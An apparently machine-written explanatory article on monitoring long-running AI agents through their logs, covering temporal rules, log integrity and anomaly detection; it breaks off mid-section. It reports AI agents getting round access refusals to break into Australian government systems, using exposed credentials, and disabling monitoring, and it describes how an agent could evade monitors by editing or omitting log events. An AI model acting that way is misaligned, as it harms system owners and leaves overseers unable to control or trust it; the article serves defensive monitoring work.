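# Monitoring deployed AI systems over long runs through their logs

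## What it means to monitor an AI system through its logs

Monitoring an AI system through its logs means judging whether the system behaves safely by reading the records it leaves as it works. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. Most agents today run on a large language model, and some work for hours or days with nobody watching. The finished product shows little about how the agent produced it, so evidence of harm done along the way has to come from the log. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compares giving a whole run a single verdict to judging a household robot by whether it made the coffee, when it has also set the kitchen on fire.

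In a hypothetical case, a research group sets up an agent to gather public spending data. The agent visits government websites, downloads budgets and contracts, and merges them into one table. The group has told it to use only public sources. It runs continuously for three days and logs 20,000 steps, about one every 13 seconds. In about 200 of those steps, websites refuse the agent access because a page now requires a login, the agent sent too many requests in a minute, or the data were never public.

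### Basic terms

An *event* is one recorded step, such as a tool call, a tool result, a message or a denied access request. The *log* is the stored record of events in chronological order. A *trajectory* is the ordered events of one agent's work on one task, so the spending agent's three days make one trajectory of 20,000 events. If three agents share a server, its log may mix three trajectories, and somebody has to separate them to find out what each agent did.

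*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such logs as semi-structured. Each record has fixed fields for the time, the kind of step, the model that ran and the earlier step that led to this one. The rest is free text, including the user's question, the pages the agent retrieved and the messages it wrote. A log contains only what a developer arranged to record, so even a long log can lack the fact needed to settle a case.

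A *monitor* is a program or model that reads events and gives a verdict or a risk score. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it for software in general as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict", where a trace is a sequence of states or actions. After t events, the monitor computes a score M(e₁, e₂, …, eₜ), often a number between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an *alarm*, a signal that an event, a trajectory or a period needs attention. While the agent is still running, the finite trace covers only the beginning of the run, so a clean record up to event 5,000 doesn't guarantee that event 5,001 will be clean. Leucker and Schallhart therefore want at least three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive.

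Many monitors also need a *baseline*, a description of normal behaviour to compare new events against. For the spending agent, the baseline might be about 280 events an hour, mostly downloads from government sites, with one refusal per hundred events. A departure from the baseline is unusual but may be safe, and the agent may also do something unsafe without departing from it.

Definitions from software operations tend to start instead from failure at the task. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes one such definition from earlier work called Who&When. A trajectory is σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), where each s is a state of the system and each a is an action. The function f(σ) is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails, and g(σ, i) is the same trajectory with action i corrected. Step i is anomalous if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1, meaning that the agent failed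 but would have succeeded if it had taken that one action correctly.

Suppose the spending agent gets into a closed database, copies what it needs and delivers an excellent table. Then f(σ) = 1, so no step counts as anomalous under the definition. The survey calls the definition quite limited and widens it to anything before, during or after execution that interrupts the task or keeps the agent from completing it effectively. But the wider definition still measures behaviour against the task, and a safety monitor needs a standard that the agent can violate even when it completes the task well.

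Such a standard makes it possible to count a monitor's errors. An alarm raised by an unsafe case is a *true positive*, and an alarm raised by a harmless case is a *false positive*. An unsafe case that raises no alarm is a *false negative*. *Recall* is the share of unsafe cases that raise an alarm, and *precision* is the share of alarms that are true positives. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.

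When unsafe events are rare, a monitor can have high recall and a low false-alarm rate but still have low precision. Suppose 10 of the spending agent's 20,000 events are unsafe, and a monitor catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Its recall is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. But 1% of the 19,990 harmless events is about 200 false alarms, so only 9 of about 209 alarms are real, a precision of roughly 4%. Someone has to review about 23 alarms for each unsafe event the monitor catches.

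The meaning of a recall or false-alarm figure depends just as much on what is counted as a case. A harmless run of the same length would also set off about 200 alarms. If the group counts whole runs instead of single events, and flags any run with at least one alarm, the same monitor has a false-alarm rate of nearly 100%.

### Where the methods come from

Monitoring computers through their logs is much older than language models. *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, the paper by Dorothy Denning that set the field's direction, appeared in 1986 and in its journal version in 1987. It described how to detect break-ins by analysing behaviour recorded in a computer's audit records, the logs of who did what on the machine. The textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective* traces the use of audit records against misuse back to a 1980 technical report by James P. Anderson. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues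 (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, turned from users to programs. They collected short sequences of system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, from normal runs and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of trouble, an early form of learned detector. Runtime verification grew out of a different tradition, the mathematical checking of software designs. It checks an actual run against a formal requirement, often a rule about the order of events. Research on the logs of language-model agents is recent. Wang, Sun and colleagues found 90 core studies, all published between 2024 and August 2026. A single event in an agent's log may contain a page of prose, whereas Forrest and colleagues worked with about 180 distinct system calls and ignored their parameters.

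### Before, during and after the run

Testing before release and monitoring after it are both ways to look for bad behaviour. A tester chooses situations, runs the system in them and checks what it does, while a monitor checks what the system does in whatever situations arise in use. Leucker and Schallhart call runtime verification a form of passive testing, and remark that it amounts to "testing forever" when monitors are built into the finished software.

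The case for doing both rests partly on practical experience. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited use. This is the company's account of its own system, though it includes the unflattering admission that its tests fell short.

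*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists ways that agents strain the assumptions of ordinary software testing, which are also general reasons to expect such gaps. The same test may produce a different trajectory each time, because the model's output varies and the available tools change. Live websites and human replies do not fit into a stable test environment. An agent's behaviour can also change after release as its memory fills or its developers update it. Testing is still needed, because a tester can safely provoke rare and dangerous situations that a monitor would find only if they happened.

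The main choice in monitoring is when to judge the agent's behaviour. *Offline* monitoring reviews the log afterwards. On the fourth day the research group can read the spending agent's whole trajectory, reread any part of it and investigate anything suspicious, but it is too late to prevent what the agent did. *Online* monitoring reads events as they arrive, so an alarm can come early enough to prevent some of the harm. How early depends on the *detection delay*, which is the number of events, or the time, between the start of unsafe behaviour and the alarm. According to *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017), offline monitoring of ordinary software adds little overhead beyond writing the log, while online monitoring detects problems earlier but inevitably adds some overhead.

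Detection alone does not change the run, but a *blocking* check can prevent an action by holding it until a person or program approves it. Waiting for approval slows the run. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each of the spending agent's 20,000 events, the approvals would add 167 hours, nearly a week, to a three-day job. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) states more generally that long unattended runs rule out the standard pattern of reviewing every action before it executes. An automatic check could be much faster, but it would still have to decide each case on the evidence available at that moment.

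OpenAI's monitor reads the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the evidence and may let the work continue. The first version was deliberately conservative, and the company has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) also warns that an over-cautious monitor can stop legitimate expert work, and recommends treating a monitor's labels as support for a decision rather than as proof of malice.

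Many of the methods researchers have studied still produce their main result only after the agent has finished working. Of the nine anomaly-detection studies in the log-analysis survey by Wang and colleagues, only four describe methods that can produce it sooner.

### Why long runs are hard

Suppose that at event 4,212 a ministry's website refuses the spending agent access to a table of payments to contractors. At event 9,050 the agent reads a file in a public code repository that happens to contain a password for the ministry's database. At event 15,700 it logs in to a database and downloads a table. Each event is routine on its own, since research agents meet refusals, read repositories and download tables all day. Together, they show that the agent got around the refusal by using a password nobody gave it.

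This is the difficulty of **scattered evidence**. OpenAI describes the same pattern in its own model, where each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that no one would approve. In the invented case, the refusal and the login are about 11,500 events, or 41 hours, apart. Forrest and colleagues used sequences of at most eleven calls, which worked for several known attacks on a mail program but could not connect events this far apart. A richer log would help. If the login event recorded where the password came from, a monitor might need only that event, but someone would have had to think of recording the source beforehand.

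Giving the monitor the whole trajectory is difficult because the record is so large. If an event averages 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the spending agent's log comes to six million tokens. A language model that can take in one million tokens at a time would see a sixth of it. A person who spent ten seconds on each event would need 56 hours. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, people already cannot check trajectories of hundreds of steps at the scale agents now produce them.

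So the monitor has to select, shorten or summarise events before it is clear which ones will matter. When the ministry's site refuses access at event 4,212, the refusal is one of 200, most of them trivial. Its importance only becomes clear at the login, nearly two days later. An offline reviewer can then go back to the refusal if the log still exists, but an online monitor can't if it has already discarded it.

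A monitor can fail on a long log even when the log fits in its context window. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language-model monitors on artificial agent trajectories of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores gave no sign of this. The other five did not fail in this way, so each model needs to be tested at the session length it will monitor. Even the longest sessions in the test were short. If a turn counts as one event, the spending agent produces 64 in about 15 minutes.

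An agent's **normal behaviour can also change** during a run. The spending agent might search for sources on the first day, download in bulk on the second, and clean data and write on the third. Compared with a baseline from day one, all of day two looks abnormal, because traffic jumps and busy websites that limit the rate of requests refuse more of them. Statisticians call a lasting change like this *drift*, whether it is harmless or dangerous.

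Forrest and colleagues noted in 1996 that people install new software and change their working habits, and that each legitimate change alters what is normal. A definition of normal that is too narrow produces many false positives, while one that is too broad misses activity it should catch. Continually updating this baseline does not solve the problem, because if an agent's behaviour gradually becomes unsafe, the baseline will shift with it. Researchers have studied this problem comparatively little in agents. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 mainly concern the evaluation of behaviour and only 14 concern validity over time, that is, whether evidence of acceptable behaviour still holds later on. These counts do not measure the quality of the research.

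Easing one of these difficulties can make another worse. A monitor that keeps more past events is more likely to connect the refusal with the login. But it also uses more events from the first day to judge the third, when the agent is doing different work and a different baseline applies.

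## Deciding what must be caught and what the log must show

### The Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI intended the model to answer from published statistics, but it broke into a server belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways.

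The breach happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. An earlier Information Age report, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, places a refusal at the portal itself, after which the agent chose to "scale the fence", in the words of the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote the prime minister saying much the same. The agent may well have been refused at both agencies, and a monitor's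 rule could treat the two refusals quite differently.

The model got in by finding a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's later statement. According to that statement, the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files while still looking for the original figure. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. Its email to the agency on 10 September had also reported no evidence of access to credentials, which doesn't entirely agree with the later statement.

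Nobody raised an alarm at the time. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed the agency 29 days after that. By the company's own assessment, its current monitoring would have detected the activity and urgently called in staff.

Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that the system should have treated a denial followed by another attempt as a red flag. A program can check for this pattern because it is defined by the order of events.

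### Writing the rule down

The rule is that after a refusal, the agent must not try that resource again until a person approves. This is a *temporal rule*, a machine-checkable requirement on the order or timing of events.

Let x be a resource, such as the ministry's table of payments in the spending agent's case. Three kinds of event matter: attempt(x), when the agent tries to reach x; refused(x), when a website or other system turns it away; and approved(x), when a person permits another attempt. *Linear temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In this notation the rule is:

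G( refused(x) → X( ¬attempt(x) W approved(x) ) )

G means "at every event", the arrow means "if this, then that", X means "from the next event" and ¬ means "not". W is the *weak until*, so p W q holds if p stays true until q happens, or forever if q never happens. The ordinary until, U, requires q to happen eventually. With U, an agent that accepted the refusal and moved on would still break the rule if nobody ever approved a second attempt.

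A program can check the formula with an *automaton*, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. Here it needs three:

- **Open:** no refusal of x is outstanding. A refusal moves the automaton to barred.
- **Barred:** an approval moves it back to open, and an attempt moves it to violated.
- **Violated:** the automaton stays here whatever happens next.

All other events leave the state unchanged. Each resource gets its own copy of the automaton. For the payments table, the spending agent's log produces this sequence:

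| Event | What the log records | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4,211 | The agent requests the payments table from the ministry's website | Open |
| 4,212 | The website refuses | Barred |
| 4,213 | The agent downloads a school budget from another site | Barred |
| 9,050 | The agent reads a file containing a database password | Barred |
| 15,700 | The agent logs in to the ministry's database and downloads the payments table | Violated |

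If a person had approved access at event 12,000, the automaton would have returned to its open state and the download would have complied with the rule. No one did, so the alarm comes at event 15,700. A check that read the tool call before it ran could have blocked the download.

The automaton connects the download with a refusal 11,488 events earlier without storing any of the events in between, although in a long run it needs one state for each refused resource. It also ignores the password at event 9,050, which keeps the rule simple but means the monitor gives no early warning when the agent finds a way in.

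### Three verdicts

The three verdicts that Leucker and Schallhart asked for depend on how a finite log could continue. The verdict is *violated* if every possible continuation breaks the rule, *satisfied* if every possible continuation meets it, and *undecided* if some break it and others meet it.

The spending agent can't be said to have satisfied the refusal rule while it is still running, because it could always be refused and then try again. So the monitor reports "undecided" after every event until a violation occurs, if one ever does. Computer scientists call a rule a *safety property* if any violation can be proved from a finite part of the log. The term applies whether or not breaking the rule would hurt anyone.

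Other rules can be satisfied for good before the run ends. Suppose the agent must eventually read a website's terms of use, and must do so before its first download from that site. Once the log shows that the agent read the terms before downloading anything, it has permanently satisfied the rule, whereas downloading first violates it.

No finite log can refute the requirement that *the task will eventually be reported*, written F reported. If an agent has logged 20,000 events without a report, event 20,001 could still be the report, and the same holds for a log of any finite length. A single report is enough to satisfy the requirement.

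A monitor can never reach a verdict on the rule that every refusal must eventually lead to a report, G(refused → F reported). Whatever has happened so far, the agent could still satisfy the rule by reporting all outstanding refusals and meeting no more, or violate it by meeting a new refusal and never reporting it. Adding a deadline lets the monitor detect violations. If the agent must report each refusal within 100 events, and it hasn't reported the refusal at event 4,212 by event 4,312, it has violated the rule.

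The end of a run also settles whether a rule was kept, because no later event can change the result. A trajectory that ends with the automaton in the open or barred state has kept the refusal rule. But the log must record that the run ended, because if the events stop without such a record, the agent may have finished, crashed or carried on without logging.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no general method can determine in advance whether a system will always keep to a fixed goal, so such a method can't replace the monitor. The proof takes an arbitrary program and constructs a system that simulates it one step at a time, switching to a different goal if the program halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a system would keep its goal could also tell whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. The result applies to unlimited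 futures and a very broad class of systems. For a deterministic system in a fixed environment, one can check any finite run by simulating it. That wouldn't help much with the spending agent, because whoever ran the simulation would need to know in advance how every live website will respond.

### Rules for a model nobody can see inside

A monitor checking a temporal rule treats the language model as a *black box*, using the events the model produces but not its weights or internal calculations. A developer can therefore keep the same rule after replacing the model, as long as the new system logs the same facts.

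The log-analysis survey by Wang and colleagues describes a system of this general kind by Kaptein and colleagues. It keeps track of the agent's identity and its path so far, and uses them to evaluate actions against predefined policies. The survey also lists four studies of execution verification, which checks a run against explicit requirements. All four relate parts of the run to an outside reference, such as a policy. Two can produce their main result while the agent is still running, and the survey finds evidence that one of these works across different agent systems. The mathematics of temporal rules is well established, but this is little evidence for how well such checks work on language-model agents.

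### Choosing what counts as a refusal

The formula doesn't define "refused" or "x", and most of the practical difficulty is in defining them. Many refusals only mean that the agent must slow down. Suppose 140 of the spending agent's 200 refusals are rate limits, and the agent waits a minute after each and tries again. The rule as written would raise 140 false alarms in three days, about two an hour. A separate rule for rate limits would make more sense, such as no further attempt for 60 seconds. After any of the other 60 refusals, the agent would still need a person's approval before trying again.

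The definition of "the same resource" matters just as much. If x is an exact web address, an agent can get round the rule by changing one character. If x is a whole website, being refused one private page bars the agent from thousands of public ones. If x is the information itself, the rule covers every route to it, but someone has to judge whether two sources hold the same information. The rule would also flag an agent that looks for a budget, reaches a login page, and then finds the same budget on another official site, as a good researcher would.

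In the Medicare case, a rule applied to each website separately would not have connected the failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare with the later attempt at the Medicare portal. If the portal had also refused the agent, that rule would have caught the next attempt there. A rule covering attempts to get the same information from any site could have raised an alarm as soon as the agent contacted the portal, before it had done anything wrong. A developer could reasonably block repeated attempts at the same site and use the broader rule only to raise a risk score.

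Even a well-defined refusal rule would miss some of the activity IT-Online describes at other Australian sites. At the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used credentials that a public mapping tool supplies for browser requests, and received configuration data and operational logs. OpenAI mentions no refusal at either site.

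A second rule could prohibit using a credential c until an authorised person issues it: ¬use(c) W issued(c). This would have flagged the Victorian key. The New South Wales credentials are harder to classify because a public tool supplied them. The rule would have missed the initial Medicare break-in, which required no credential.

Arora lists four kinds of behaviour that current monitors are likely to miss: slow, persistent attempts; coordination between agents; an agent editing its own logs; and using an authorised tool for an unintended purpose. A counting rule could help catch slow attempts, and a rule on shared resources could help catch coordination. A rule can also prohibit editing logs, since that is a specific action. Misuse of an authorised tool is the hardest to write a rule for, because the tool call may look the same whatever its purpose. Arora also warns that without clear limits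 on what an agent may do, companies end up checking it against a vague idea of good behaviour.

### What the log has to record

The log must hold different information for each part of the refusal rule. For an attempt, it should record the agent, the resource and the full request. In the Medicare case, the agent sent its instructions through a public interface, so a log containing only the address and whether the request succeeded could have looked like ordinary use. For a refusal, the log should include enough of the reply to distinguish a rate limit from a login page. An approval record should name the approver and state what the approval covers and when it expires. If the scope is missing, an approval to read one table might be treated as permission to copy the whole database.

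The log must also preserve the order of events. Suppose an agent sends two requests at once, and the refusal of the first arrives before the logger has recorded the second. In the log, the second request then looks like a new attempt after a refusal. Recording when the agent sent each request, as well as when the logger received the record, prevents this mistake. The records also need a common clock. The two Information Age articles, for example, date the Medicare breach to 18 and 19 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States.

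When a task involves several agents, a main agent might meet a refusal and give the job to a second agent, which then tries another route. If the log stores their trajectories as unrelated, neither appears to break the rule against working around a refusal. The monitor needs a record of who delegated the work so that it can apply the refusal to the shared task.

Wang and colleagues found that these links and permissions are often missing. They compared only 16 logging methods in detail, which commonly record inputs, outputs, timings and local context. Connections between agents are recorded less consistently, and they describe only three approaches that record permission information. Their explanation is that a logger can often copy a tool's output directly, whereas a developer has to deliberately link an action to the permission that allowed it.

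If the log lacks that information, later analysis can only infer it. Watson, one system in the survey, reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may help an investigator, but it is weaker evidence than a record made at the time. The same would be true of a model's guess about whether someone had given permission.

Well-chosen fields can also make old logs easier to search. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's review of recent incidents involves 50 petabytes of data and reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day. If every event had reliable fields for the resource and any refusal, a simple program could first pick out the runs in which an agent tried again after a refusal. It would still miss cases without a refusal, such as the Victorian access key.

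### Logging inside the agent and at its boundaries

A developer can collect events inside the agent's software or at the points where the agent interacts with other systems. Wang and colleagues call the first approach *integrated instrumentation*. For example, a wrapper around a tool can save the tool's name, inputs and result every time the agent calls it. AgentTrace, one of the systems they describe, wraps an agent's methods this way and also records reasoning the agent makes explicit. Other systems use OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording software activity, to link each operation to the larger one that started it.

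Integrated logging can show that a web request belonged to the question about skin medicines, came from a particular agent and followed a particular plan. But it covers only the operations that the developer has instrumented. If the agent writes a short program that contacts a website directly, the tool log may contain the command that started the program but none of the program's requests.

The alternative is *boundary interception*, which records activity at a tool, network gateway or operating system. AgentSight uses small monitoring programs in the operating system to observe the agent's exchanges with its language model and the agent's effects on the computer. Another system sends delegated work through a shared gateway between agents and outside services. These methods can capture actions that the agent's own software doesn't log. A gateway might record the direct web request in the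 previous example, if the agent couldn't bypass it.

Boundary records usually have less context. A gateway may record that a server in the group's network downloaded a file, but not which agent requested it or whether anyone approved it. Matching the request to a task by time alone becomes unreliable when several agents use the same server. Including an identifier in each tool call that also appeared in the network record would make the match much easier.

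The two methods make up for each other's gaps, but Wang and colleagues found only a few approaches that combine them. Both are worth having for the refusal rule. The agent's software can record the task and the delegation, while the boundary can show which requests went out. A separate approval system should record permissions, because an agent's claim that someone approved its action isn't good evidence that anyone did.

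### A uniform format does not give uniform meaning

Records from different sources need a common format before one program can read them all. Most systems that Wang and colleagues discuss use hand-written conversions, so each new source needs a new converter. FOAP instead uses a language model to help convert records while the agent is running. It handles changing structures better, but in its prototype evaluation, conversion was less successful when events were more varied, and delays grew with more complex or simultaneous events.

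Even a successful conversion may not preserve what an event means. Suppose the spending agent requests a private page from each of three websites. The first returns an "access denied" error. The second returns a login page with a status code indicating success. The third returns an empty table. A converter could put all three into the same "tool result" format, marking the first as an error and the others as successes. The refusal rule would then miss two of the three refusals.

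A converter can also cause false alarms. If it labels every error as a refusal, an ordinary retry after a server crash will look like a violation. A developer should therefore test each source with known examples of private pages, rate limits, empty results and server failures, and check that the monitor receives the right label for each. Keeping the original record with the converted one also helps, because someone can then correct the conversion and run the rule again.

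### When a safe and an unsafe run leave the same record

Even an excellent monitor with a correct conversion can't decide some cases. Suppose the spending agent logs in to the ministry's database with a password. The ministry may have agreed by telephone to let the group use the password, or nobody may have given permission. The agent receives the same inputs and takes the same actions either way, and the log doesn't record telephone calls. The two logs are therefore identical, although only the run with permission is safe.

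A monitor that reads only the log must treat the two runs the same way, so it either raises a false alarm in the authorised run or misses the unauthorised one. Li and colleagues prove a version of this result for *goal drift*, which occurs when the goal a system is pursuing departs from the one set by its principal, the person or institution with authority over the goal. They point out that applying the result to a different question requires a new pair of indistinguishable runs. The two versions of the database login are such a pair for the question of whether the system had permission.

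In one of their examples, a coding agent must update service A through an alias, a name that directs the update to a service. The alias points to A in one case and to a different service, B, in the other. If the agent receives identical responses in both cases, its record can't show which service it updated. An authenticated service identity would distinguish the two cases.

Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record, and neither does having a monitor choose at random. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm with probability a when it reads the record that the safe and unsafe runs share. Its probability of a false alarm on the safe run is a, and its probability of missing the unsafe run is 1 − a, so the two always add up to 1. A person who reads only that record faces the same limit, because the proof doesn't depend on how the monitor reaches its verdict.

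More events won't necessarily solve the problem either. With the refusal rule, "undecided" means that later events could still change the verdict, but here the whole run may be over and the missing fact is about the outside world. Li and colleagues state that extra information Z is enough exactly when any two runs with the same record and the same Z must have the same correct verdict. In the database case, Z could be a trustworthy list of the passwords the ministry has allowed the group to use.

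OpenAI's account of the Victorian incident gives a real example of this kind of missing fact. The company says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, because that depends on the health information agency's access policies. If the agents' logs don't contain those policies, reading the logs more carefully won't settle the question.

The argument rules out perfect verdicts on runs that share a record. Such runs may be rare, and a developer has to establish whether they can occur in a particular deployment. A monitor can still be very accurate on other runs. Li and colleagues accept that statistical detection can be useful when researchers have tested it under stated conditions. Suppose 100 logins leave the same record and 2 of them are unauthorised. The monitor can't identify the 2 from the record, but it can hold all 100 for review by someone who can see the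 permission list. Whether that is worth the delay depends on how much damage an unauthorised login could do.

The result also doesn't require a human to check every uncertain case, because a program could consult the permission list automatically. Li and colleagues make strong claims about human judgement elsewhere in their paper, but they base them mainly on the separate question of who has the authority to decide what the agent should do and what belongs on the list.

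### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can make an unsafe run look safe. If it deletes the refusal at event 4,212, the automaton stays open and the later download raises no alarm. The concern is practical, because OpenAI has said that its agents disabled parts of an internal monitoring system (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). Arora, in The Indian Express, calls records that the monitored agent can edit "a real weak point".

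The log should be *append-only*, meaning that the logging system can add new records but can't change or delete old ones. The agent shouldn't have permission to write to it. A separate service, running under a different account and preferably on a different machine, should receive and store the events. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the monitor's rules, turn off the logger or create approval records. Append-only storage doesn't prevent an agent with write access from adding a false record that a person approved its next attempt.

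A *hash chain* makes later changes easier to detect. A hash function turns a piece of data into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can easily find different data with the same fingerprint. For event eₜ, the logging service calculates

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

where H is the hash function and hₜ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. If someone changes event 4,212, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the fingerprints after it. But a person or agent with control of the whole file could recalculate them all. The logging service should regularly send its latest fingerprint to a separate system that the agent can't reach.

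None of this protects an event before it reaches the logging service. If the agent controls the software that sends its events, it can leave one out, and the hash chain will preserve an incomplete log. Sequence numbers can reveal a gap if something other than the agent assigns them. If the logger sends regular signals, a missing signal can show that it has stopped working. Boundary records provide another check. If the network gateway records a request to the ministry's database and the agent's log has no matching tool call, someone should find out why.

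## Learning what normal activity looks like

A temporal rule covers only behaviour that somebody thought to forbid, and some misconduct, such as misusing an authorised tool, is hard to express as a rule. The alternative is to collect past runs, learn what they have in common, and raise an alarm when a new run looks different.

The procedure is much the same whatever the model. A developer gathers runs that seem harmless and fits a model to them. The model gives each new event or run an *anomaly score*, which is higher the less it resembles the runs the model was fitted to. The developer then sets a threshold, for example the score that only 1% of a separate batch of harmless runs exceed. The weak point is the choice of runs, because a run that seems harmless may not be. The Medicare breach went unnoticed in OpenAI's records for up to 54 days, and a detector trained on those records during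 that time would have treated it as normal.

### Averages and unusual combinations

The simplest baseline is an average and a standard deviation for each metric. The score is z = (m − μ)/σ, where m is the latest value, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the spending agent logs 280 events in a typical hour, with a standard deviation of 40. An hour with 400 events then has a z of 3, which is enough to catch an agent stuck in a loop.

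Comparing each measurement only with its own average misses values that are ordinary on their own but odd together. Suppose the agent's downloads and refusals per hour usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, because requesting more pages leads to more refusals. If both are two standard deviations above average in one hour, the agent was just busy. If downloads are two standard deviations above average but refusals are two below, the agent may have found a password.

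The *Mahalanobis distance* tells these hours apart. If x is the list of current metrics and μ the list of their averages, then

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each metric varies and how the metrics vary together. For two metrics with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, this comes to

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The busy hour scores (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36, or 4.4. The suspicious hour scores (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36, or 40. If the metrics roughly follow a normal distribution, only 1% of harmless hours score above 9.2, so only the suspicious hour raises an alarm.

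*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) describes AMDM, a monitor based on this distance. AMDM converts about 15 metrics into z-scores and combines them into five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and cost. It compares each score with its moving average and computes D² for all five together. The averages keep updating during the run, so gradual misbehaviour can shift them.

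Shukla simulated three kinds of office work and injected four kinds of anomaly, including agents departing from their instructions and sudden jumps in cost. AMDM, which combines moving averages with the Mahalanobis distance, detected departures from instructions after 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits on each metric. Moving averages alone took 9.8 seconds, and the Mahalanobis distance alone took 10.1. AMDM's false-alarm rate was 0.9%, compared with 4.5% for fixed limits. The monitoring added less than 3% to the cost of the simulated work.

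The 0.9% figure is less impressive than it looks because Shukla doesn't report the recall. When each method was set to catch 95% of all the anomalies, AMDM had a false-alarm rate of 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for fixed limits. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for speed. Its text says AMDM was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed limits, but its table implies 6.7 seconds. Shukla also collected 8,400 real events from a workplace assistant over two weeks, and two people labelled the anomalies in them, but the paper reports no separate results for these events. The measured evidence for AMDM therefore comes from anomalies where the experimenter decided how the metrics would change.

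Any monitor of this kind can detect only problems that affect its metrics, so it misses a hallucination unless an existing metric changes when one occurs. Hourly totals also discard the order of events within the hour, so the spending agent's login at event 15,700 only adds one to the count of logins.

### What usually comes next

A *Markov chain* represents the simplest kind of order by giving each possible next event a probability that depends only on the current event or state. A developer can estimate these probabilities by counting. Suppose past logs contain 50 refusals that were not rate limits. The agent asked a person after 40 of them, moved on to another topic after 9, and tried another route to the same data after 1. The estimated probabilities are 0.8, 0.18 and 0.02.

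The *surprise* of an event is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

| After a refusal, the agent | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a person | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Moves on to another topic | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Tries another route | 0.02 | 3.91 |

Under the chain, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its surprise is the sum of theirs. In a long run, one unusual event barely changes that total. If the spending agent's other 19,999 events have an average surprise of 0.5, one workaround raises the average for the run to only 0.5002. In a window of ten events, the same workaround raises the average from 0.5 to 0.84. A monitor should therefore score short windows or single events as well as whole runs.

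Rare events also have unreliable scores. The 0.02 is estimated from a single past workaround. Something the agent has never done after a refusal has an estimated probability of zero and an infinite surprise. The usual remedy, *Laplace smoothing*, adds a small constant to every count. If there are five possible next events and the constant is 1, such an event gets a probability of 1/55 and a surprise of 4.0, while the surprise of the workaround falls from 3.9 to 3.3. With so few refusals to learn from, the constant has a large effect on whether an alarm goes off.

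The bigger problem is that the chain scores each event using only the one before it. When the spending agent logs in to the database at event 15,700, the score depends only on event 15,699. If agents often log in to databases after downloading a file, the login is unsurprising, and the refusal 11,488 events earlier doesn't affect its score. A developer could make the next event depend on several earlier ones, but with 20 kinds of event there are already 3.2 million different sequences of five, far too many for the log to contain examples of them all. Adding a particular fact to the state, such as whether a refusal is still outstanding, is more practical, but someone then has to decide which facts are worth keeping, much as they would when writing a rule.

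A *recurrent neural network* learns what to keep. It holds a list of numbers, h, and updates it at each event:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

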